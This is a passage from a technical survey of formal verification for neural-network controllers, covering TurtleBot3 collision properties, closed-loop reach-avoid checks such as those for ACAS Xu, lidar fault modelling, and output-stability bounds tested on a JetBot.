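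Only two policies passed all six checks, and their scores on this measure were far apart. The first scores about 2.4 and may drive forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 m away. The second scores about 1.1 and never drives forward when the obstacle is within 0.88 m. The difference matters when the target is near an obstacle. If the target is 0.5 m in front of a wall and the robot approaches the wall head-on, the robot has to keep driving while the front reading falls from 1 m to 0.5 m. The first policy may do this, but the second will turn away and can reach the target only from another direction, if at all.

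The score is a best case. At 0.42 m, the policy drives forward for at least one combination of the other inputs, but it may turn away for most combinations.

### What the checks found

Amir and colleagues trained the 780 policies with three algorithms, 260 with each. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each command will eventually bring. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, making commands that led to high rewards more likely. PPO does this too, but it uses a second network to estimate future reward and limits how far each update can change the policy.

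In total, 778 policies violated at least one of the six properties: 752 violated a collision property, and another 26 violated only loop properties. Both policies that passed all six were trained with PPO.

| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that violated a collision property | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Policies with an alternating loop | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 260 |
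| Violations among answered full-turn queries | 112 of 250 | 125 of 407 | 56 of 452 |
| Full-turn queries without an answer | 270 of 520 | 113 of 520 | 68 of 520 |

PPO had the fewest collision violations and the fewest full turns, but it did worse than Reinforce on alternating loops. Of Reinforce's 125 full-turn violations, 120 were turns to the right. A single ranking of the algorithms would hide these differences. The 780 policies come from only 156 training runs on a single task, so they are less varied than 780 separately trained policies would be. Each algorithm ran with 52 random seeds, and each seed contributed five policies from different stages of training.

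The full-turn figures are less certain than the others because many of those queries timed out. Two-step queries usually finished within minutes, but the twelve-step full-turn queries usually took hours. With a limit of 12 hours, 9.6% of all 4,680 queries ran out of time. All of them were full-turn queries, which make up a third of the total, so nearly 29% of that group went unanswered, including more than half of DDQN's. The study reports violations in 44.8% of DDQN's full-turn queries but counts only answered ones, so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 73%. PPO's share is at most 24%, even if every unanswered query has a violation.

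More training sometimes made a policy worse. Amir and colleagues compared the five policies from each seed and found cases where a full-turn property held at one stage of training but failed at a later one. There were 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. A proof applies only to the exact weights that the verifier examined, and these results suggest that it may not hold after further training.

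They also tested some of the findings on a physical TurtleBot3 and report that policies flagged by the verifier did misbehave.

### Verification compared with a gradient attack

A gradient attack can look for violations with less computation than verification. It starts from one input, calculates how each value affects the scores, and repeatedly changes all values slightly in the direction that favours the forbidden command. Amir and colleagues used this attack on the three collision properties for all 780 policies, with the same margins as before. It found violations in 1,421 cases, while verification found them in 2,126.

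The attack found 88% of the known violations for Reinforce, but only 58% for PPO and 53% for DDQN. Someone who relied on the attack would conclude that DDQN, with 405 violations, was much safer than Reinforce, with 671. The verifier found almost the same number for both, 765 for DDQN and 761 for Reinforce.

A gradient attack with more starting points and longer searches would probably have found more violations than this one did. This attack started only from the centre of the box and made 40 changes of 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The angle to the target started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attack could not reach angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. Still, no number of failed attacks can prove that a property holds, whereas the verifier proved it in 214 of the 2,340 cases, subject to the margin.

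### What a violation leaves open

A counterexample does not show how often the robot will meet such an input. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a SAT answer alone does not distinguish a policy that almost always violates a property from one that does so extremely rarely. They also found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. A violation rate measures how large these regions are, but not how often the robot enters them.

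A counterexample also does not show that the input can occur physically, because the queries treat the inputs within one step as independent of each other. This is fairly reasonable for the lidar readings, since placing a thin post on each beam at the right distance could produce almost any combination. But the collision queries also allow the target to lie inside the obstacle that the front beam hits, a position that the robot could never reach.

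A policy may never bring about some physically possible inputs. For example, a policy that always turns away from a wall at 30 cm will not drive the robot to within 18.5 cm of it, so a wrong decision at 18.5 cm matters only if the robot starts there or something moves into its path. Only a closed-loop check could determine whether the robot gets that close. Marzari and colleagues still see a practical advantage in single-decision checks, because standard verifiers can handle them without a model of the environment.

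Sometimes a counterexample shows a fault in the property rather than in the network. In the ACAS Xu tests, one property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. *Reluplex* found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. Another counterexample confirmed a genuine error, already seen in simulations, in which one network differed from the original lookup table. The developers planned to correct it by retraining.

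### Later versions of the queries

The fixed threshold of 0.185 works because every forward step is 5 cm long. For a robot that can choose its speed, the permitted distance has to depend on the command. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the seven beams but trained policies with two continuous outputs, one for speed and one for turning. Their forward-collision query describes a violation as

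x₃ − 0.17 < 0.015 · y₀,

where y₀ is now the speed output. The left side is the free space in front of the robot and the right side is the distance it will cover in one step. With a reading of 0.18 there is 0.01 of free space, so the property forbids speed outputs above about 0.67 and permits slower ones. The queries for obstacles to the side add a condition on the turning output.

The results were similar to those of the earlier study. In a simpler task, with a point-like agent and four distance readings, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found violations in all five. Corsi and colleagues found that none of hundreds of trained policies was safe for every input. They also caution that the robot can collide even if its policy satisfies every property, because an obstacle may stand between two beams. At a distance of 18 cm, neighbouring beams are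 about 9 cm apart, so a chair leg could easily fit between them.

The same study uses the violations after training to divide the inputs into regions where the policy is safe and regions where it may be unsafe. A shield, a program that replaces unsafe commands, is switched on only in the possibly unsafe regions. For five mapless-navigation policies, the shield was active between 1.3% and 61.7% of the time instead of always. For this task, however, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification step to save time and relied on a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

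A proof for one robot can also apply to another, because the constraints refer to a list of distances. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a verified shield for eleven beams, 18° apart, with a range of three metres. To use it on a physical Hello Robot Stretch 2, the researchers converted the robot's lidar data into the same eleven numbers. They did not need to repeat the verification as long as the converted readings stayed within the bounds used in the proof. The proof covers only those eleven numbers, so it does not rule out errors in the conversion.

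He and colleagues use states the robot has passed through instead of handwritten boxes. They apply their test of commands under sensor noise to these states, letting each input deviate by up to 0.01. They then take nine commands from the resulting range and simulate the robot's motion for one control interval on a map of the obstacles. Starting from recorded states avoids the problem of impossible inputs, but the checks cover only small neighbourhoods of those states and require a map. He and colleagues also state that testing nine commands does not formally prove closed-loop safety.

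In their trials with a physical Jackal robot, about 99.2% of the recorded states passed the check, but 8% of the runs ended in a collision. Even in those runs, 91% of the states passed. A run can include up to 300 decisions, so a small share of bad ones is enough to cause a crash.

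## Collision avoidance over a whole run

Even if every move a robot makes is permitted, it can end up in a place where every further move causes a collision. Suppose the TurtleBot3 drives down the middle of a dead-end passage whose two walls converge at an angle of 20°. When it is 66 cm from the point where the walls meet, each wall is 11.5 cm from its centre. Its corners are 11.3 cm from its centre, so it has barely enough room to turn round and leave. If it instead takes another 5 cm step forward, each wall is only 10.6 cm from its centre. The policy has no command for reversing or stopping, so the robot can only turn, which pushes a corner into a wall, or step forward, which jams both front corners.

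None of the three collision queries in the previous section forbids that step. The front reading was 66 cm, above the 18.5 cm threshold, and the queries for the neighbouring beams apply only if all the other beams have at least 20 cm of room. The step itself causes no collision. The problem is the position it leaves the robot in, which a verifier can detect only by also checking the robot's next decision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the single-decision properties that *Reluplex* tested on the ACAS Xu networks "only sanity checks".

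### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether those networks prevent collisions. It assumes favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. It ends in a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

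Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, dividing the collision states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated which states could lead to it one second earlier, then ran the networks on those states to check whether their advice would lead into the set. If a chain of these steps reaches back to the start of an encounter, there is a path to a collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any collision they found on the original system, without rounding.

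The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, so the advice may not be at fault. In another case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back towards that path. In a third, the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, although both values describe the same direction. The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the aircraft collide a few seconds later.

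Random simulation rarely finds these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

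The collisions show that the proof about a head-on intruder was not enough to keep the aircraft apart. They do not show that a network can pass every single-decision check and still crash, because *Reluplex* had found that these networks failed some checks. The dead-end passage shows that possibility more directly. For own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that no collision is possible. Their proof covers the version of the system with rounded inputs, not the original.

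### The reach-avoid property

A reach-avoid property states the requirement for a whole run. Let I be the set of starting states, G the goal set, A the unsafe set and T the number of steps allowed. The property requires that for every starting state x₀ in I

xₜ ∈ G for some t ≤ T, and xₜ ∉ A for every t ≤ T,

where xₜ is the state after t steps. The second half is collision avoidance and the first is progress with a deadline.

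The deadline makes progress easier to check, because a recording of T steps in which the robot never enters G is enough to refute the property. But the property requires nothing after step T, so a robot that hits a wall at step T + 1 can still satisfy it.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a benchmark that illustrates the start, goal and forbidden sets. A robot starts with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. Within 30 steps of 0.2 seconds each, it must reach the square where both coordinates are between −0.5 and 0.5, without ever entering the square where both are between 1 and 2. The forbidden square is on the straight line from start to goal, so the robot has to drive around it.

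### One step of the computation

A verifier works with whole sets of positions because it cannot simulate each of the infinitely many starting points. A sensor model turns the set of possible positions into a set of possible readings. A network verifier turns the readings into a set of possible commands, and a motion model turns the positions and commands into the next set of positions. The verifier checks that this set does not overlap with an obstacle, then repeats the process from the new set.

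The exact sets soon have complicated shapes, so the verifier replaces each one with a simpler shape that contains it. If the enlarged sets never touch an obstacle, neither does the robot. If one of them does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only positions the robot can never reach.

A robot that drives straight at a wall shows how quickly the enlargement can grow. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, measured by a single beam, and suppose that its policy moves it forward by

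u = 0.5(d − 0.5)

at each step, so that it gradually approaches a point half a metre from the wall. It starts somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 m away, which means that the first move is between 0.25 and 0.35 m. A verifier that treats distance and move as independent calculates a smallest next distance of 1.0 − 0.35 = 0.65 m and a largest of 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 m. In reality, the robot that starts at 1.0 m moves only 0.25 m and the one that starts at 1.2 m moves 0.35 m. The true range is 0.75 to 0.85 m.

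| Step | True distance (m) | Computed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 to 1.200 | 1.000 to 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.750 to 0.850 | 0.650 to 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.625 to 0.675 | 0.425 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.563 to 0.588 | 0.238 to 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.531 to 0.544 | 0.031 to 1.044 |

The true range halves in width at each step, while the computed range widens by 50% and would be about 38 km wide after 30 steps. If a distance of 0.1 m counts as touching the wall, the proof fails at step 4, although the robot never gets closer than 0.5 m.

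Cutting the starting range into smaller pieces helps only a little. Pieces half as wide give results half as wide, but at this rate of growth the width doubles again in less than two steps. With four state variables, halving each range also produces 16 pieces to check.

Tracking how the quantities depend on each other works better. If the verifier records the next distance as a formula in the starting distance, 0.5d + 0.25, the error in this example disappears. For a real network, the formula becomes a pair of linear bounds, so some error remains, but it usually grows more slowly. Akinwande and colleagues' tool uses both methods. It first computes a plain box for each step, then carries linear bounds across several steps where the check fails.

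### Lidar on a known floor plan

With one beam and one wall, the reading is the distance to the wall. On a real floor plan, the relationship between the robot's position and the reading is less regular. When the robot passes a corner, a beam that was hitting a nearby wall can suddenly hit one several metres away.

Sun and colleagues divide a known floor plan into regions. Within a region, each beam hits the same obstacle edge wherever the robot is, so the point where the beam hits is a linear function of the robot's position. To find the boundaries, they draw a line from every obstacle corner backwards along every beam direction until it meets another surface. The robot crosses one of these lines exactly when the corresponding beam moves past the corner. For a floor plan with 12 corners, this gives 137 regions with 8 beams and 142,487 regions with 298 beams. Even the larger division took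 less than a minute and a half to compute.

The regions, subdivided by any further state variables such as speed, then become the nodes of a graph. The method first assumes that the robot can get from any node to any other in one step. It removes the connection from one node to another when a solver proves that no position in the first, with the readings and command that follow from it, leads to the second. Next it marks as unsafe every node that contains part of an obstacle, then repeatedly marks every node with a connection to an unsafe one until there are no more to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked node never hits an obstacle, however long it drives.

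This set can leave out safe starting states, so the method is not guaranteed to find the largest safe set. One part of a region may lead towards an obstacle while the robot only enters another part, and the graph does not distinguish the two.

Most of the computing time is spent analyzing the network. For a policy with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, finding the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons took between one and four minutes per region. At two minutes each, 142,487 regions would take more than six months on the same computer. Sun and colleagues time the individual stages but do not present a finished safe set for a whole floor plan. They also assume linear motion and a lidar that always faces the same way, as on a drone that moves without rotating, whereas the TurtleBot3's lidar turns with the robot.

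Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, dropped the fixed heading and studied a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives through corridors with right-angled turns. A neural network turns the lidar readings into a steering angle, and the throttle stays constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide and must stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 decisions, which is long enough to get through the first turn.

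The verifier could handle about 40 beams, while the car's lidar has 1,081. The main obstacle was the lidar model, as the network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. When the car's position is uncertain, a beam near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of beams.

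Beams that run almost parallel to a wall cause a second problem, because a small uncertainty in heading becomes a large uncertainty in distance. If the wall is one metre to the side, a beam 75° away from the perpendicular measures 3.86 m, and turning the car by one degree can change that by 27 cm. For a beam 10° away from the perpendicular, the same turn changes the reading by about 3 mm.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

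Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on the neural-network benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for verification tools. The 12 problems are based on nine systems, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. In eight problems the property holds, and a tool must prove it to solve the problem. In the other four the property is false, and a tool only has to finish computing the sets of reachable states. CLIPPER solved six of the first group and all four of the second. CORA, an established reachability tool, solved eight problems in total, and the remaining tools solved between four and seven. No tool solved the quadrotor, with 12 state variables over 50 steps, or the docking spacecraft.

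Three of the problems resemble robot navigation. In each, a vehicle moves on a plane and the network controls how its heading and speed change. CLIPPER and CORA both proved all three.

| Problem | Network | Length of run | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 30 steps, 6 s | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation 2 | Same size, trained to resist altered inputs | 30 steps, 6 s | 106 s | 7 s |
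| Unicycle | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | 50 steps, 10 s | 79 s | 13 s |

CORA was faster on all three, probably because it can store sets as tilted shapes. CLIPPER stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When a vehicle turns, the set of its possible states rotates, and an upright box around a tilted set contains a lot of empty space. If a square rotates by 10° per step and is replaced each time by the upright box around it, its width grows by 16% per step and nearly quadruples after a quarter turn. CLIPPER compensates by splitting the sets more often, which takes time.

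CLIPPER verified the second navigation controller about 8 times faster than the first, and CORA verified it about 36 times faster. Training a network to resist altered inputs may therefore also make whole runs easier to verify, though one pair of controllers is weak evidence.

These results are further from mapless navigation than the problem names suggest. The networks receive the vehicle's exact position, heading and speed, so the problems leave out the lidar model that took much of the effort for the racing car. The starting sets are also small. In the unicycle problem, the starting positions fill a square with sides of 0.05 units, about ten units from the goal. The motion model also moves the vehicle in a straight line during each 0.2-second step and checks for obstacles only at the end of the step.

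### Guarantees without a time limit

Some step-by-step computations can be extended to runs of any length. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two simplified aircraft systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. For the system that gives turning advice, they divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million cells and used a network verifier to find every piece of advice that could occur in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They then tracked which cells an encounter could reach. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, and it contained no collisions. A further step would have produced the same set, so the proof also holds for all later times.

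As with the toy car of Prebet and colleagues, a condition on each command can replace the step-by-step computation altogether. For the robot and the wall, the condition is

d ≥ 0.5 ⇒ u ≤ d − 0.5.

The policy above meets this property because it moves the robot by only half of d − 0.5. The robot therefore always stays at least half a metre from the wall, and no error builds up however long the run is.

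Finding the condition is the hard part. For the narrowing passage, it would have to require room to turn after every forward step. Seven beams cannot establish this in general because of the gaps between them.

### More than one learned controller

When several robots each run a learned policy, every robot's movement changes what the others measure, so a full analysis has to track all of them together. Five robots with four state variables each have 20 in total, more than any of the benchmark problems above. Checking the robots two at a time keeps each problem small, but it can miss collisions in which a robot swerves to avoid one neighbour and hits another.

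Julian and Kochenderfer examine part of this problem. Their system may have to neglect one intruder while it avoids another, and they ask how long it can do so safely. They could prove safety if the neglected intruder was at least 24 seconds from coming within 2,000 feet, assuming the aircraft flew straight on, but the proof failed at 20 seconds. They also note that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the aircraft, because such an intruder could chase it. The same limit would apply between robots of the same model, since they are equally manoeuvrable.

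Ground robots, unlike aircraft, can stop. If every robot satisfies passive safety, none of them drives into another, and a verifier doesn't have to analyse their policies jointly to show this. But two robots that meet in a doorway may wait for each other forever. They then satisfy the "avoid" half of the property but fail the "reach" half, and a verifier needs a model of both policies to detect this failure.

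### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs depend on the model of motion, obstacles and sensors, and some fail after modest changes to it. Julian and Kochenderfer tested this on their second system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The proof held when the pilot's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. The failure might be due to over-approximation, so it does not prove that a collision can happen.

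A reaction delay of three seconds had a larger effect. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the aircraft and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an earlier instruction to climb, rises past the intruder, and the system then reverses its advice. In the model, repeated reversals of this kind could lead to a collision. A rule against reversing a second time restored the proof. For the turning system, allowing a position error of up to 5% made the proof fail and the network queries take about a hundred times as long.

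Ivanov and colleagues also tested their controllers on the physical car. About 90% of the runs were safe when all reflective surfaces in the corridor were covered, and lidar faults caused the remaining crashes. The car crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered. A metal surface can deflect a laser beam so that it never returns to the sensor, and the lidar then outputs its maximum range, as if the wall had an opening in it. This error of several metres is far larger than any small tolerance Δ an engineer might add to the safety margin. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by inserting the same fault patterns, but they could not train a controller that was robust to them.

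*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same car, includes these faults in its model. It uses real scans to train a classifier that predicts which beams will fail at a given position, and the model sets those beams to the maximum range. The study also adds a network intended to restore the correct readings before the controller receives them, and reports a proof that the car with this network stays safe under the modelled faults. The classifier was trained only on scans from one track, and the proof does not include a bound on its errors, which Waite and colleagues leave to future work. A corridor with metal surfaces in different places would require new scans, a new fault model and a new proof.

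## Bounded change of output under small changes of input

A lidar's readings differ slightly from one scan to the next, even when the robot and its surroundings are still. Output stability requires that such small differences change the command only slightly.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, write the property as

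‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖∞ ≤ δ for all x,

where x₀ is one particular input, N(x₀) is the network's output for it, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the components. In other words, if no input value changes by more than ε, no output value may change by more than δ. (This ε has nothing to do with the reaction time in the stopping-distance formulas.)

To turn the property into queries, an engineer first runs the network on x₀ to compute the constant N(x₀). An output violates the property if it rises more than δ above its original value or falls more than δ below it. Each case needs its own query, so a network with two outputs needs four. The queries share a precondition, which is a box around x₀ with sides of length 2ε.

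### A corridor example

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and measures the distances a and b to the walls on its left and right. A very small network sets its speed to

1 − ReLU(2(a − b)) − ReLU(2(b − a)).

At most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so the speed equals 1 − 2|a − b|. The robot drives at 1 m/s in the middle of the corridor and slows down as it drifts to one side.

If both distances are 0.8 m and ε is 0.02 m, each reading lies between 0.78 and 0.82 m, the two readings differ by at most 0.04 m, and the speed stays between 0.92 and 1. The property therefore holds for δ = 0.1.

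Interval propagation cannot prove this. Both 2(a − b) and 2(b − a) lie between −0.08 and 0.08, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.08, and interval propagation bounds the speed between 0.84 and 1. That range allows a drop of 0.16, which would violate the property. Such a drop is impossible, because both neurons would have to output 0.08 at once, and that would require each wall to be farther away than the other.

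Linear bounds remove the error. For z = 2(a − b) between −0.08 and 0.08, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 0.04, and ReLU(−z) is at most −z/2 + 0.04. When the verifier adds the two bounds, z cancels, leaving 0.08, the true maximum.

### Lipschitz bounds, smooth driving and discrete commands

A proof of the ε–δ property covers only the box around one x₀. A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. It requires that

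‖N(x) − N(x′)‖∞ ≤ L‖x − x′‖∞

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where L is a constant. The corridor network satisfies this with L = 4, because opposite errors of size ε change a − b by 2ε and the speed by 4ε. From such a bound, the ε–δ property follows at every input with δ = Lε. The reverse is not true. An engineer could prove the ε–δ property at a thousand recorded inputs and still know nothing about the rest.

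Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but the smallest valid one is hard to compute. A simple way to get an upper limit is to add up the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron, take the largest sum in each layer, and multiply these largest sums together. For the corridor network this gives 4 × 2 = 8, twice the true value. With ε = 0.02, the speed can therefore change by at most 0.16, the same limit that intervals give. In deep networks, the overestimate can multiply from layer to layer until the limit is too large to be useful.

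Smoothness over time is a different requirement, which compares the successive commands of a moving robot. The robot's inputs may change by much more than ε between decisions. At 1 m/s and five decisions per second, for example, it gets 20 cm closer to a wall ahead between decisions. A policy can therefore be stable at every input it receives and still make the robot move jerkily. The TurtleBot3's alternating loop is an extreme case, in which the command flips at every step even if small errors in either set of readings would not change the command for that set.

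The TurtleBot3 policy also has discrete commands, so a small input change either leaves the command the same or switches it to another. The robot keeps its command if the highest score leads by more than 2δ at x₀ and no score moves by more than δ within the box. In the worst case, the leading score falls by δ and the runner-up rises by δ, and the leading score is still higher. For one of the three training algorithms in the TurtleBot3 study, the lead was below 0.042 in three quarters of ordinary decisions. In those cases, the condition can hold only if every score moves by less than 0.021.

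This condition is stricter than necessary, because scores can rise or fall together without changing the ranking. A verifier can instead search the box for an input that gives another command the highest score. Grese and Pasareanu describe several versions of this check in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. Local robustness rules out any change in the network's choice, while targeted robustness rules out only a particular change. For the TurtleBot3, switching from left to right may be harmless, but switching from left to forward in front of a wall is dangerous. A sensitivity check varies one input and holds the others fixed to show which readings most influence the command.

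### Choosing the limit on input changes

The limit ε should reflect possible sensor errors, and a single number rarely fits all inputs. The TurtleBot3 policy's inputs run from 0 to 1, but a change of 0.01 means 1 cm for a lidar reading and 3.6° for the direction of the target. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore gives each input its own limit εᵢ, which is zero for an input that the robot knows exactly.

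Sensor datasheets often list the standard deviation σ of the measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, no finite limit covers all of them. Everett and colleagues suggest ε = 2σ, which covers about 95% of the errors in one reading. However, seven independent readings all stay within 2σ only about 72% of the time, so in more than a quarter of decisions the scan would fall outside the box that the proof covers.

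To cover all seven readings in 95% of decisions, ε has to be about 2.7σ. To cover every reading in a run of 300 decisions with the same probability, it has to be about 4.2σ. For a lidar with a σ of 1 cm, the second requirement raises ε from 2 cm to 4.2 cm. The corridor robot's speed may then change by 0.17 m/s, so the property with δ = 0.1 no longer holds.

A constant error, or bias, may require an asymmetric box. If a lidar reads up to 3 cm too long but never too short, the true distance lies between the reading minus 3 cm and the reading itself. Grese and Pasareanu describe checks with separate limits for increases and decreases. These checks can also show that a network reacts more strongly in one direction than in the other.

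### What a box of independent errors gets wrong

A perturbation set contains the altered inputs for which the command must stay nearly the same. The box is one choice of perturbation set, and it treats the errors in all inputs as independent. This is reasonable for random noise in separate lidar beams, but many other errors affect several inputs together.

Suppose the lidar is mounted up to one degree askew. As in the racing-car example, the reading of a beam that meets a wall at a shallow angle can change by 27 cm. A box that includes this error needs a limit of 27 cm for the shallow beams, so it also contains scans in which one of these beams reads 27 cm too long and its neighbour 27 cm too short. No rotation of the lidar can produce such a scan, but a verifier may still return it as a counterexample.

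At the same time, a small box misses some of the most common faults.

| Fault | Effect on the input | Does a small box include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each reading changes a little | Yes, up to the chosen limit |
| Constant offset | All readings change by the same amount | Yes, if the offset is small enough |
| Dropped beam | One reading jumps to the maximum range | Usually not |
| Missed obstacle | All values that describe the obstacle disappear | No |
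| Delay | The policy receives readings from an earlier moment | Only if little has changed since |

Widening the box to include a dropped beam makes the property too restrictive. The limit for that beam has to span most of the sensor's range, so a command that satisfies the property can hardly depend on the beam. If any beam might fail, and the box includes the case where all of them fail together, only a nearly constant command can satisfy the property.

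A better perturbation set has a separate box for each fault. Each box sets one beam to its maximum range and allows small errors in the others. Seven beams require seven boxes for one dropped beam and another 21 for two. For the 1,081 beams of the racing car's lidar, covering every pair of dropped beams takes 583,740 boxes. Even then, we can't expect a policy to keep its command if the dropped beam was the only one that hit a chair leg.

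Sensor delay is also hard to describe as a small error. When a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s makes the measured distance 10 cm too long. For a beam that has just passed a corner, the error can be several metres.

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues compared two noise models for a simulated car with 61 lidar beams. The first added normally distributed noise to the readings. The second, "pixel noise", replaced some readings completely, as failed beams or raindrops might. They took three scenes from successful parking runs and defined two dangerous commands for each. Without noise, the car's network gave none of these commands. With normally distributed noise, it gave one of them, strong acceleration with a sharp left turn, for up to 11% of the noisy inputs. Overall, this noise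 did more harm than pixel noise.

The comparison is rough because the strength of the two kinds of noise is measured on different scales. Bellotti and colleagues also checked randomly drawn inputs one at a time, so their percentages are estimates and are not proven for a whole range of inputs. Under heavy noise, the car often stayed where it was. They suggest that it had learned to move only when moving was safe. But strong noise pushes readings outside the range from training, so the car may have stopped for no useful reason.

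### Choosing the limit on output changes

The tolerance δ should be based on how much the output can change before the vehicle becomes unsafe. The robot in the stopping-distance example needs 0.7 m to stop from 1 m/s. With 0.8 m of free space, it could stop in time from up to 1.08 m/s, so noise can safely raise its speed by up to 0.08 m/s. A drop in speed is usually less dangerous, so the tolerance for decreases can be larger.

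For steering, the tolerance depends on how long an error lasts. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s has 5 cm to spare on each side of a doorway. If noise turns it off course for one decision of 0.2 s, it travels 20 cm in that time and can be off by about 14°. If a constant sensor offset keeps it off course for a metre, it can be off by only about 3°. A proof for single decisions covers both cases with the same δ, so an engineer who expects lasting errors has to choose the smaller value.

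The limit δ also applies only to how far a command can differ from N(x₀). If x₀ is the true set of distances and two scans each deviate from it by up to ε, their commands can differ from each other by up to 2δ. A robot that tolerates command changes of at most 0.1 m/s between scans therefore needs a proof with δ = 0.05 m/s.

### The JetBot experiment

Bukhari and colleagues tried to prove the property for a JetBot, a small robot with a camera and an onboard NVIDIA computer. They built a track from Lego road plates, took 385 images from different positions, and marked the centre of the path in each. The network takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels and outputs the two coordinates of the path's centre, which the robot uses to calculate its motor commands. The network has 234,136 parameters, almost 500 times as many as the TurtleBot3 policy.

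They trained one version on the images alone and another with an added penalty for violating the property. For the second, they used a gradient search to look for the altered image within ε of each original that most violated the property, then trained the model to reduce the violation. This version satisfied the property much more often in tests and made better predictions for altered images. Such training cannot guarantee the property, so they then used verifiers.

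Most of the tools gave no usable result. Bukhari and colleagues found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification because it was designed for networks that classify inputs rather than output coordinates. They also tried DNNV, a program that gives access to several verifiers, but could install only four of the verifiers. Reluplex and BaB did not support some of the network's operations, nnenum stopped with a general error, and ERAN returned "unknown".

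The Matlab toolbox NNV did produce bounds on the output. For one image, they were as follows.

| Training | ε | Horizontal position (pixels) | Vertical position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| With the additional penalty | 0.001 | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| Either version | 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

These bounds are too wide to be useful. The original output can lie anywhere between 9 and 107, so one end of the range is always at least 49 pixels away from it, and the bounds cannot prove any δ below 49 on an axis of 112 pixels. With ε = 0.01, the bounds cover the entire image, even though 0.01 is a small change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit camera is about 0.004, and a shadow can easily change a pixel by many steps.

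Bukhari and colleagues attribute the wide bounds to the network's sensitivity to small changes. The bounds may equally be wide because the calculation is imprecise, as with the computed minimum of 0.84 in the corridor example. The version trained with the penalty satisfied the property far more often in tests, yet its bounds are slightly wider, which suggests that much of the width comes from the tool. A gradient search on the same image would help to separate the two explanations. The network actually produces the outputs found by the search, so the true range must include them and lie within the computed bounds.

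The network's two max-pooling layers also made verification harder. They divide their input into windows of four values and keep the largest in each. An exact verifier may have to consider which value is largest in each of the 3,920 windows. The maximum of two values a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), but expressing the maximum of four this way takes three ReLU neurons, which would add 11,760 neurons across all the windows.

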